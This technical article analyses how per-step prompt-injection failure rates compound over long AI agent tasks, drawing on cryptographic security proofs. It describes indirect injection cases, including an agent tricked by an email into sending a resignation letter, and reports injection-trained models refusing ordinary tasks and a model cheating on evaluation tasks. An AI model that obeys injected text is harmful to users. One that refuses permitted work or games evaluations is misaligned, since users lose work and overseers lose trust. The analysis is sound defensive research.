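# Composing per-step security guarantees across multi-step agent pipelines

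## Agent steps, injected instructions and the language of security proofs

In computer security, composition means building a large system from smaller parts and working out what the parts' guarantees imply for the whole. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have had techniques for proving that a protocol made of many secure pieces is itself secure, and for calculating how much security is lost with each added piece. AI agents raise the same problem. An agent may take hundreds of actions on one task, many of them after reading text written by strangers, and its developers can usually say only how often it resists manipulation on a single occasion. Whether that rate implies anything for the whole task depends on what it measures and which attackers it was measured against.

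### The agent loop

Willison (2025) defines the term in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM (large language model) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. A tool is any function that the surrounding software runs when the model's output calls for it, such as a web search, a shell command or a bank transfer.

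*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads this prompt and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The text that the model reads on a given pass is its context. A step is one pass of the loop, in which the model reads its context and issues a tool call or an answer, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of steps on one task.

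Earlier material stays in the context as the loop runs. In Codex, each prompt is normally an exact prefix of the next, which reduces the computation needed for repeated queries. Once the text passes a length threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version of the conversation. An email that the agent opened at step 3 is therefore still in the context at step 80, or has left traces in the shorter version.

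### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to follow instructions it should ignore. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides them in content that the agent reads while doing its task, such as a web page, a shared document or the output of a tool. This attacker needs no access to the agent, since sending an email can be enough.

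OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to look for weaknesses in its browser agent. In one demonstration, the attacker placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email, treated its text as authoritative, and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

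The weakness comes from how a language model processes text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart inside the database engine, so the engine never runs what the visitor typed. A language model has no such division. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, including both the user's request and the stranger's email. Developers can mark the outside text with delimiters or warnings, which often helps. But Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *AgentSecBench* that nothing in the model's arithmetic forces the influence of the marked text to zero.

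Telling an agent to ignore all outside text would defeat its purpose, because the user wants it to read the email and use the web page. Developers usually aim to train models to follow instructions only from trusted inputs and to treat everything else as context. *SecPO* (2026), a recent method for hardening models, has the same aim. The line between instructions and context is not always clear, however. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that is asked to summarise one issue in a software project's tracker, finds on the page that the issue depends on another, and summarises both. Text from the page changed the task, and the user got a better answer as a result.

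An exposure is a step where the agent reads content that an attacker could have written, whether or not that content is malicious.

### Security games and advantage

Cryptographers usually define security through a game of the form described by Shoup (2004) in *Sequences of Games*. A challenger runs the system according to fixed rules, and an adversary interacts with the challenger to try to make a specified event happen. The rules determine what the adversary may see and do, and how much computation it may use. Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, suggest 10,000 computers running for ten years as a plausible upper limit for a patient and well-funded attacker. The system is secure if no adversary within the rules can make the event happen with a probability noticeably above some target.

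Shoup's worked example is public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching secret key can read it. The game runs as follows.

1. The challenger generates both keys and hands over the public one.
2. The adversary chooses two messages.
3. The challenger flips a coin, encrypts one of the two messages accordingly, and hands over the result.
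4. The adversary guesses which message it was.

An adversary who ignores the encrypted text and guesses blindly is right half the time, so the target probability is 1/2. The adversary's advantage is the distance from that target:

advantage = | Pr[guess is correct] − 1/2 |

An adversary's advantage is the gap between its probability of winning a game and a target probability, which depends on the game. When the adversary has to guess a random bit, the target is 1/2, so guessing right 51% of the time gives an advantage of 0.01. When it has to forge a signature, the target is 0, because an ideal system would never accept a forgery. The target can also be the probability of a matching event in a second game, in which the same adversary faces a different challenger.

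Alpay and Alpay put prompt injection into this second-game form. Their attacker may write or influence the documents and tool results that the agent reads, but cannot edit the system prompt or the defence's code, and the user's request is harmless. The attacker wins if the agent discloses a protected secret, emits a marker showing that the injected instruction took over, or selects an action that the user's policy excludes. Alpay and Alpay then run the same task with harmless content in the attacker's place and subtract:

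advantage = (violation rate with the attacker's content) − (violation rate with harmless content)

The subtraction accounts for errors the model makes without an attacker. If an assistant makes a wrong payment in 0.3% of runs with planted text and in 0.2% of runs without it, the attacker is responsible for wrong payments in 0.1% of runs. The experiments in *AgentSecBench* are small, using two Qwen models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They detect violations by searching for exact strings, so they miss paraphrased secrets. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that, although a violation shows the system is insecure in that game, finding none does not certify that it is secure in general.

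Most figures in cryptography come from security proofs. A proof bounds the advantage of every adversary within the rules, including those using methods nobody has thought of yet, assuming that some mathematical problem is hard. Most figures about agents are measured rates, which cover only the attacks that the testers tried.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which entrants wrote text for one slot in one outside source, such as a marketing email in an inbox the agent was checking. Entrants could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which harmful action they had to trigger, which is more than a real attacker would normally know. However, the agent ran for only one turn after reading the text, so entrants could not watch its reaction and follow up within the same conversation. An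 attempt, meaning one try against one test scenario, is a different unit from an exposure. A competitor can make a hundred attempts on one scenario, and the agent starts from the same point each time, whereas an agent exposed a hundred times during one long task still has the earlier exposures in its context.

### The security parameter and "negligible"

A lucky guess can break almost any cryptographic system. If the secret key consists of 128 random bits, one blind guess succeeds with probability 2^-128, or roughly 3 in 10^39. In *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations*, Rosulek writes that an attack this unlikely to succeed "should not really count as an attack", whereas one that works half the time should, and that the line has to fall somewhere in between. Rosulek compares 2^-40 to the chance of a royal flush in two consecutive poker games, and 2^-60 to the chance that the next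 meteorite to hit the Earth will land inside a small square printed on the page.

Cryptographers draw the line with the help of a security parameter, written λ, which is often the length of the key in bits. Rosulek likens it to a knob, Boneh and Shoup to a dial. Each extra bit of key halves the chance of a blind guess, which is 1/2^λ, and the price is a longer key and slower encryption. A probability that depends on λ is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ. In symbols, f is negligible if, for every constant c,

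λ^c · f(λ) → 0 as λ → ∞

By this test, 1/2^λ is negligible. The function 1/λ^5 also tends to zero, but it fails the test because multiplying it by λ^6 gives λ, which grows without limit.

The definition uses polynomials because theorists model a realistic attacker as one whose running time is at most polynomial in λ. In Rosulek's example, such an attacker makes λ^42 guesses, which raises the chance of success to about λ^42/2^λ, but this still tends to zero as λ grows. A negligible chance of success stays negligible however often a realistic attacker repeats the attack.

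Strictly, "negligible" describes how a function behaves as λ grows, so a fixed nonzero rate such as 0.1% cannot be negligible. Engineers deploying a real system choose one value of λ and quote the resulting number. In that setting, Boneh and Shoup use the word more loosely, for an advantage that may as well be zero for all practical purposes. A rate of 0.1% is too high even for that looser sense. It is close to 2^-10, which Rosulek's table of small probabilities lists next to a full house in five-card poker.

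### An assistant with 200 exposures

For example, the owner of a small firm might ask the assistant that handles its accounts to go through the month's correspondence with suppliers, check each invoice against the supplier's website, pay the invoices that match, and write to the suppliers about the rest. The assistant reads 200 emails and web pages from outside the firm, so the trajectory contains 200 exposures, plus the steps at which it sends mail and makes payments.

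The agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that practitioners single out this combination as dangerous. Together, these capabilities let a stranger use an email to make the agent send the firm's records to the stranger's address. The power to make payments adds a kind of harm that doesn't require access to private data.

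*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) counts a leak against an agent only if a reference agent does not have the same leak. The reference agent has the same plan and the same software checking its tool calls, but its model never obeys untrusted content. This is more precise than counting every obeyed injection as a failure. Suppose Alice authorises an agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an attacker writes "send your calendar" without asking for a meeting and the agent obeys, the attacker learns nothing that a genuine meeting request would not also have revealed, so this does not count as a failure. If the email instead gets the agent to include a password-reset code, it does count, because no genuine request would have produced the code.

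Dongol's definition covers only information leaks, so a payment to a stranger needs a wider version of the same comparison. For the accounts assistant, a failure is an email or payment that an injected instruction caused and that a reference version of the assistant, which never obeys outside text, would not have sent or made. Mentioning a suspicious email in the owner's summary is not a failure. If a supplier lies about the amount on both the invoice and the website, paying it is not a failure either. The supplier has committed fraud, but the reference version would also have paid.

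Now suppose that the assistant follows an injected instruction, and fails in this sense, at 0.1% of exposures. Suppose also that the attacker has planted an instruction in each of the 200 items, as a cautious owner would have to assume. The 0.1% figure is illustrative. It is also optimistic, since the lowest attack success rate per attempt for any of the 13 models in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran was 0.5%. A planted instruction stays in the context, so the assistant may act on it many steps after reading it. That failure still counts against the exposure that caused it.

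The 0.1% is the per-step failure rate, written p, so p = 0.001 at each exposure. The owner cares about the whole-task failure rate, which is the probability that at least one step of the trajectory goes wrong. One payment to a thief makes the month's task a failure, even if the other 199 exposures went well. On the per-step rate, Christodorescu and colleagues caution that training a model never to do something gives a statistical guarantee, whose probability depends on the inputs and the surrounding context. By the last exposure, the assistant's context may contain 199 earlier items from the same attacker.

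The owner has a guarantee about one step and wants one about the whole task. Does the first imply the second? If so, how much weaker is the bound for the whole task than the bound for a single exposure, and what must be true of the assistant and the attacker for the implication to hold?

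## How small failure rates add up over a long task

The accounts assistant fails at 0.1% of exposures and has 200 exposures in the month. If the failure rate is 0.1% at each exposure, elementary probability gives an upper limit on the failure rate for the whole task.

### The union bound

For any two events A and B,

Pr[A or B] = Pr[A] + Pr[B] − Pr[A and B]

A run in which both events happen appears in both of the first two terms, and the last term removes the duplicate. Without it the right-hand side can only grow, so Pr[A or B] ≤ Pr[A] + Pr[B]. The same step works again with "A or B" as one event and C as the other, and so on for any number of events. The result is the union bound. If F_i is the event that the agent fails at exposure i, then

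Pr[F_1 or F_2 or … or F_n] ≤ Pr[F_1] + Pr[F_2] + … + Pr[F_n]

If each of the n terms is at most p, their sum is at most np. For the assistant, np = 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, so the chance of at least one failure during the month is at most 20%. This bound holds however the failures are correlated.

An exact figure needs an assumption about that relationship. The simplest is independence, which means that a failure at one exposure leaves the odds at every other exposure unchanged. The assistant then gets through one exposure safely with probability 1 − p and through all n with probability (1 − p)^n, so

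whole-task failure rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each step fails independently with probability 0.001, a 200-step task has an 18.1% chance of at least one failure. Adding the per-step probabilities gives 20%, which is higher because it counts a run with two failures twice.

In each cell below, the first figure is the union bound (capped at 100%) and the second is the independence formula.

| Failure rate per exposure | 10 exposures | 100 exposures | 200 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
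|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% / 9.6% | 100% / 63.4% | 100% / 86.6% | 100% / 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1% / 1.0% | 10% / 9.5% | 20% / 18.1% | 100% / 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 1% / 1.0% | 2% / 2.0% | 10% / 9.5% |
| 0.005% | 0.05% / 0.05% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 1% / 1.0% | 5% / 4.9% |

The two figures nearly agree while np is small, because two failures in the same run are then rare. Once np reaches 1, the union bound is useless because a probability can never exceed 1 anyway. At that point, about 63% of runs fail if failures are independent.

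An owner would normally start with a limit for the whole month and work back to p. If that limit is 1%, the union bound requires p to be at most 0.01/200, or 0.005%. Assuming independence relaxes the requirement only to 0.00503%. The 0.005% limit is one hundredth of the lowest rate per attempt in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below this limit, a tester needs about 60,000 independent test exposures without a failure.

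### Failures that coincide

Suppose that in one month out of a thousand something makes the assistant obey every planted instruction, and in the other 999 it obeys none. The failure rate at each exposure is still 0.1%, but the whole-task failure rate is also only 0.1%. At the other extreme, no month contains more than one failure. Each of the 200 exposures then fails in a different set of months, so their probabilities add up to a whole-task rate of 20%. Both cases average 0.2 failures per month, so a log that records only this average can't be used to distinguish them.

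When a single failure ruins a task, clustered failures make the task less likely to fail than independent failures with the same per-step rates. Zhenpeng Li (2026) proves a version of this in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*. If the failures are "associated", a strong form of positive dependence, the formula for independent failures gives an upper limit on the whole-task failure rate.

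Measuring how often pairs of steps fail together isn't enough to show whether an estimate that assumes independence is too high or too low. Li constructs two three-step systems in which every step fails half the time and every pair of steps fails together 27% of the time, slightly more than the 25% that independence would give. At least one step fails in 73% of runs in one system and 96% in the other, while independence would give 87.5%. Nobody can measure every combination of steps in a 200-step agent, which is a good reason to fall back on the upper bound np, the number of steps times the per-step failure rate.

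### The first failure, given everything before it

There is another way to do the sum, which follows a run in order and stops at the first failure. Let h_i be the probability that the agent fails at exposure i given that it has not failed at any earlier one. Exactly one exposure can be the first to fail, so the probabilities of the different places for it add up without overlap:

whole-task failure rate = Σ Pr[no failure before i] × h_i

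Each factor Pr[no failure before i] is at most 1, so the whole-task failure rate is at most h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n. By the chain rule of probability, the exact rate is 1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_n). If every h_i is at most p, this rate is at most 1 − (1 − p)^n. The steps need not be independent, because each h_i is already conditioned on no earlier step having failed.

That makes the rates harder to measure. A developer who tests the assistant on one malicious email in a fresh conversation has estimated h_1, but the formula also includes h_137, the rate for an assistant that has already resisted 136 messages. Tests that start every trial with a fresh context do not measure these history-dependent rates. Suppose the rate starts at 0.1% and climbs evenly to 0.3% by the last exposure. The h_i then sum to 40%, and the exact whole-task rate is about 33%, compared with 18% if the fresh-context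 rate applied to every exposure.

The union bound has the same requirement, although its formula doesn't show it. The bound holds however the failures depend on each other, but it needs the correct failure rates. Pr[F_i] is the failure rate at exposure i of this task, averaged over the histories that lead up to it. Using a fresh-context rate instead assumes that history makes no difference, so np is no longer a proven limit.

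### False alarms add up too

A defence can also fail by blocking something harmless. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of steps, independently, and each block ends the task, then 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% of 100-step tasks will end in a wrongful block. With the accounts assistant's 200 exposures, this would happen in 87% of months. Tightening a filter to reduce missed injections towards 0.005% normally increases wrongful blocks, and both rates compound over the same steps.

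Agents often get another try after a refusal. If retries were independent, with a false alarm rate of 1%, a false alarm would add one step and three in a row would have a one-in-a-million chance. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) measured what happens when refusals are not independent. They ran small open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging work, with a limit of ten steps per task. Some of the models had extra training against prompt injection with two published methods, StruQ and SecAlign. The tasks contained no real attacks, but the experimenters added attack-like phrases to 30% of the tool results.

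Models trained with SecAlign or StruQ often failed on their first action, before any tool result had arrived. The base models, without this training, produced a valid first action in about 97% of tasks. Models trained with SecAlign refused to use their tools in 46% to 47% of tasks, and models trained with StruQ produced malformed actions in 69% to 71%. Mistral-7B ran out of steps in 50% of tasks without the extra training and in 99% with SecAlign. In one example, the model was asked to find a report in a folder, but it insisted that it could not access files and repeated this until it reached the step limit.

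The first-step failure rate is a poor predictor of the whole-task failure rate. With SecAlign, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B refused at the first step about equally often, but Llama ran out of steps in 36% of tasks and Mistral in 99%. With StruQ, the Llama model failed at the first step 77% of the time but still finished 80% of tasks within the limit, so most of its retries must have worked. The effect of a false alarm on the whole task depends on whether the model repeats it on the next try.

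*The Autonomy Tax* also reports a test on harmless technical text containing security vocabulary, such as advice on bypassing certificate checks in a development environment. The StruQ and SecAlign models refused 25% to 71% of these passages, and the base models refused none. Meta's own version of SecAlign, on Llama-3.1-8B, did far better on agent tasks, taking a valid first action in 95% of them and running out of steps in 14%, close to the base Llama-3 model's 13%. So training against injection doesn't have to ruin an agent, at least on tasks this short. The worst figures can't be assumed to hold for today's much larger models, but failure rates compound over many steps regardless of model size.

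### Long tasks with no attacker

Ordinary mistakes raise the same question, and there is more data on them. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agents' success rate against the time people took. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers reported that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. They had too few tasks to measure 95% horizons with any confidence.

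Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a single number per agent explains these curves. Suppose the agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, measured in human minutes. This chance is the hazard rate, and a constant one is the independence formula with minutes in place of steps. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope:

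Pr[success on a task of length t] = (1/2)^(t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon, now a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that does a day's work correctly half the time gets through two days a quarter of the time. By the same arithmetic, an accounts assistant with a steady 0.1% failure rate has a half-life of about 693 exposures.

Under the exponential model, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the data at the time, METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged the difference to be within the noise and found that the exponential fitted the agents' curves about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve, but offered no formal test of the fit. People did not follow the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which would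 imply 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual success rate was above 20%.

Newer data do not fit the half-life model well. On METR's estimates as of February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. A constant hazard would have put the 80% horizon at more than four and a half hours. Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis that same month in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another analyst had fitted a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, its shape, sets whether the hazard rises or falls over time. A shape of 1 means a constant hazard, and anything lower means a falling one. The fitted shape was below 1 for every agent, mostly near 0.6, and was 0.37 for humans.

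The assumed shape of the hazard matters most for short tasks and high reliability, where a per-step guarantee would be useful. If an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours, its 99% horizon is nearly nine minutes under a constant hazard and about 30 seconds under a Weibull hazard with shape 0.6. Ord notes that METR's own curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than the Weibull does and fits the data slightly better, so nobody knows the true figure.

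A deeper problem is that these curves may not show how the risk of failure changes within a single task. If an agent survives each hour with probability 0.9 on half of its tasks and 0.5 on the other half, it fails 30% of all tasks in the first hour, 24% of the remaining tasks in the second and 19% of those left in the third. The hazard is constant within each task, but it appears to fall across the set because the hard tasks tend to drop out first. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves that if METR's curve for an agent is shallow enough, constant, falling and rising hazards within tasks can all produce it, and more data on the curve cannot distinguish them.

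Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the hazard changes over the course of a task. When an agent attempts a task twice, its chance of succeeding both times reflects twice that task's accumulated hazard. If the hazard is constant, this equals the chance of succeeding once on a task twice as long, so the curve for double successes sits exactly one doubling of task length away from the ordinary curve. The gap is wider if the hazard falls and narrower if it rises.

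Zhao applied this to METR's published runs, which number more than 40,000 in the first release and 24,000 in the January 2026 update. No model's 95% interval lay entirely above one doubling, so the data give no evidence that hazards fall within a task. For the five strongest models in the first release, the whole interval was below one when Zhao compared runs launched at different times, which points to a rising hazard. The evidence from the update is less clear, because three of the five models that Zhao could test that way showed the same pattern, but none of the ten strongest models did in a separate analysis restricted to tasks with a measured human time.

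These results rest on assumptions that the data cannot check, including that repeated runs of one task are independent and that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. Even a firm result could have another explanation, that long tasks are harder for agents than the time humans take on them suggests. Only experiments on the same task at several lengths would settle this. The sign of the trend is still unknown, so using a rate from short tasks in the formula for long ones is not justified.

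METR is also running out of tasks hard enough to measure the latest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that most of the tasks behind the original horizons take people eight hours or less, and in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) METR acknowledges that even its updated set has relatively few tasks that the latest models fail. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web summary of METR's statements. A whole-task failure rate also depends on how failure is defined. In June 2026 METR could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success.

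### Voting at every step

If per-step errors ruin long tasks, an engineer can try to remove them at each step before they accumulate. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system named MAKER that did this. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counted as failure.

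MAKER gives each move to a separate model call. The call receives the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the resulting position, which surrounding software passes to the next call. The model doesn't receive the rest of the history, so its context stays the same size throughout the task. In the tests, error rates per step stayed stable as the number of disks rose. Discarding the history makes the history-dependent rate equal to the fresh-context rate, which works here because the position of the disks contains everything that matters.

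For each move, MAKER samples answers from the model until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose one sample is wrong with probability e, and in the worst case all the wrong samples agree with each other. The wrong answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − e)/e)^k)

When e is small, this is roughly e^k. Each extra vote of lead multiplies the error by about e, so a small increase in k allows many more steps. With e = 0.1%, roughly the error rate of the model Meyerson and colleagues chose, a lead of two lowers the error per move to about one in a million. A task of a million moves would still fail about 65% of the time. A lead of three lowers the error per move to one in a billion and the failure rate for the whole task to 0.1%.

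The lead needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 95% chance of a perfect run with e = 1%, k must be 3 for a thousand steps, 4 for a million and 6 for a billion. The total number of samples grows as n ln n. This efficiency depends on keeping each step small. If one call had to produce many moves, its samples would rarely match exactly, and the expected number of samples would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call.

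Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and a required lead of three votes, and the run finished without errors. They discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since the error rate rose to about 10% past 700 tokens. The filter mattered mainly because errors were correlated. If errors were independent, at most one or two of the million moves should have had two wrong answers in their first two votes. Without the filter the count was much higher, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

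Those stubborn moves show that voting over repeated samples removes errors caused by chance in the sampling, but not errors caused by the input. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a theorem on this for majority votes. If each input has its own error rate, then as the number of voters grows, the vote's failure rate tends to the share of inputs on which a single voter is wrong more than half the time, plus half the share on which it is wrong exactly half the time.

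If 99.9% of emails never mislead the model and the other 0.1% mislead it nine times out of ten, one sample fails on 0.09% of emails. A large vote fails on 0.1%, because the wrong answer wins the vote on every misleading email. Given the average error rate of 0.09%, the formula for k, the lead an answer needs to win, would predict almost no failures over a month. But an attacker looks for the emails in the bad 0.1%. Under MAKER's rule with a lead of three, an email that fools one sample 90% of the time fools the vote 99.9% of the time. The filter for long or malformed answers doesn't help if the planted instruction leads to a short, well-formed payment.

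Polling different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models on legal questions was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such agreement is stronger among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. No attacker caused these mistakes, which were on exam-style questions, and text written to fool models could be more or less likely to fool several of them at once.

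Zhenpeng Li illustrates the effects of correlation with two steps that each fail 5% of the time. If the steps are independent, at least one fails in 9.75% of runs and both fail in 0.25%. With a correlation of 0.3, which Li measured in a real system, those figures become 8.3% and 1.7%. The correlation therefore makes a chain that breaks on any failure safer, but a pair of redundant checks, which fails only if both do, fails nearly seven times as often.

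### Certificates from prediction sets

The calculations above need a per-step failure rate as input. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that lets a developer choose that rate in advance, with a proof, for steps that have a correct label. Li's August 2026 paper applies it to a two-step system for detecting network attacks. A language model first sorts a piece of traffic into one of five categories, such as normal or denial of service, and then names the attack variant from four options.

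The method replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers. The developer scores a few hundred cases with known labels, where each score is one minus the probability the model gave the true label. To allow an error rate α of 5%, the developer sets a threshold that about 95% of these scores do not exceed, with a small correction for the sample size. For a new case, the prediction set contains every label whose score is within the threshold. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its true label is equally likely to fall at any rank among theirs, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. The proof needs no assumption about the model, so this bound holds even if the model is badly calibrated or inaccurate, though a poor model produces larger sets.

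Li uses the union bound to cover both steps. If the set at each step misses the true label at most 5% of the time, both sets contain their true labels at least 90% of the time, however the errors are related. In tests with six open models on two collections of network traffic, both sets contained the true labels in 92.7% of runs on average. One of the 12 model and dataset combinations fell just short, at 89.4%, which can happen because the 90% guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples.

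If two steps fail at rates p_1 and p_2, and both fail together at rate q, the exact rate at which at least one fails is p_1 + p_2 − q. A developer who can show that q is positive may therefore claim a tighter certificate than p_1 + p_2. Li uses upper confidence limits for p_1 and p_2 and a lower one for q from a separate audit sample. With more steps, subtracting the overlap of every pair can underestimate the failure rate. If three steps always fail together at rate p, the result is 3p − 3p = 0, although the true rate is p. Li's valid version links the steps in a tree and subtracts only the overlaps along its links. With three steps the tree has two links, so the result is 3p − 2p = p, which is correct.

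On audits of 3,500 and 1,376 runs, certifying the two steps separately and subtracting the overlap gave an average upper limit of 9.9% on the failure rate, only slightly below the union bound's 10%. Recording whether each complete run failed gave 8.6%. On audits of about 400 and 100 runs, even this direct method gave 12.4%, worse than the union bound, because small samples produce wide confidence limits.

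The proof requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. Li tested what happens when they are not by calibrating the first step on one collection of traffic and running it on the other. The true label was missing from the set in every one of 2,000 cases, for all six models in both directions. Two of the models still ranked the right label first in more than three quarters of cases, but with less confidence than the threshold required. Nearly all the sets were empty, which at least made the failure visible.

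Li's experiments stop at two steps, and the number of steps is fixed. An agent takes a varying number of steps, and what it reads at one step depends on what it did earlier. With 200 exposures, keeping the whole task's failure rate under 1% allows each step only 0.005%, and the method then needs at least 19,999 calibration cases per step before its threshold can exclude any label. Finally, an attacker who writes an email to get past the assistant is not drawing from the same distribution as the calibration data, so the 0.005% limit that the union bound would add up is not proven to hold.

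## The hybrid argument, step by step

An agent's owner can add up failure rates over a task only if each step's rate holds against the attacker the agent will meet, and testing can't establish that. Cryptographers get such rates from proofs that cover every attacker within a given limit on computing power. They extend the result from one component to many with the hybrid argument, a proof that replaces real components with ideal ones one at a time and adds up how much each replacement can change the attacker's chance of success.

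The hybrid argument compares whole systems because the union bound alone is not enough. The union bound adds up the probabilities of events, such as the agent obeying the email at exposure 12, and encryption often has no such event. An attacker might combine faint statistical hints from a thousand encrypted messages, even though the encryption did not fail at any identifiable message.

### Replacing one component at a time

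The argument compares a real system of t components, as engineers built them, with an ideal system in which each component is replaced by a counterpart that is secure by definition. For an encrypted message, the counterpart could be an encryption of zeros of the same length, which carries no information about the message's contents.

An attacker here is a program that interacts with one of the two systems, without knowing which, and ends by outputting 0 or 1. Its advantage is

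A = | Pr[output is 1 in the real system] − Pr[output is 1 in the ideal system] |

If A is tiny for every attacker within the budget, no attack works noticeably better on the real system than on the ideal one. Otherwise the attacker could tell the two systems apart by outputting 1 whenever its attack worked.

The proof defines a row of systems between the two. In H_0 all t components are real. In H_1 the first is ideal and the others are real, and in general H_i has i ideal components followed by t − i real ones, so H_t is the ideal system. The neighbours H_(i−1) and H_i differ only in component i. Write y_i for the probability that the attacker outputs 1 in H_i. Then

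y_0 − y_t = (y_0 − y_1) + (y_1 − y_2) + … + (y_(t−1) − y_t)

because every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values (the triangle inequality), so

A ≤ |y_0 − y_1| + |y_1 − y_2| + … + |y_(t−1) − y_t|

The right-hand side has t terms that add up to at least A, so at least one of them is A/t or more. Suppose t = 4 and the attacker outputs 1 with probability 0.70 in H_0 and 0.68, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.50 in H_1 through H_4. Its overall advantage is 0.20, and the gaps between neighbours are 0.02, 0.07, 0.01 and 0.10. The average gap is 0.05, so at least one gap must be 0.05 or more.

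H_2 is used only in the proof. The attacker was designed to distinguish H_0 from H_4, so its output on H_2, a mixture of the two, may be meaningless. But it still outputs 1 with some probability, and the sum uses only the probability of that output for each hybrid.

### From the whole system to a single component

A reduction connects this arithmetic to security. It is a program that attacks one component by using an attacker on the whole system as a subroutine. It receives a single component c and must determine whether c is real or ideal.

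1. It picks a position i between 1 and t at random.
2. It builds ideal components for the positions before i and real ones for the positions after i.
3. It puts c in position i.
4. It runs the attacker on the assembled system and outputs whatever the attacker outputs.

If c is real, the attacker faces H_(i−1), and if c is ideal, it faces H_i. Averaged over the random choice of i, the reduction outputs 1 with probability (y_0 + … + y_(t−1))/t when c is real and (y_1 + … + y_t)/t when c is ideal. Subtracting one from the other cancels every term except y_0 and y_t, so the reduction's advantage is exactly A/t. The reduction works without identifying which pair of neighbours has the large gap.

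Suppose a proof shows that no attacker has an advantage above ε against a single component. The reduction attacks a single component, so A/t ≤ ε, and therefore A ≤ tε.

"No attacker" always means no attacker within some running time, and the reduction uses part of that time to build the other t − 1 components. *Lecture notes on Indistinguishability* (Reyzin, 2019) accounts for this time. If a component resists every program that runs for time T, and building the rest of the system takes time s, the conclusion covers only attackers that run for time T − s. The difference hardly matters when s is a second and T is ten years, but the proof would give no guarantee if s were larger than T.

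Most of the effort in a hybrid argument goes into finding hybrids that a reduction can build. A blog post, *hybrid argument* (2016), compares the method to proof by induction, which also has a fixed outline but different details for every problem. Its author noticed the pattern while reading proofs about imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's decisions. Larsen and Schürmann (2025) expressed the similarity to induction as a formal rule and implemented it in Nominal-SSProve, a framework for computer-checked security proofs.

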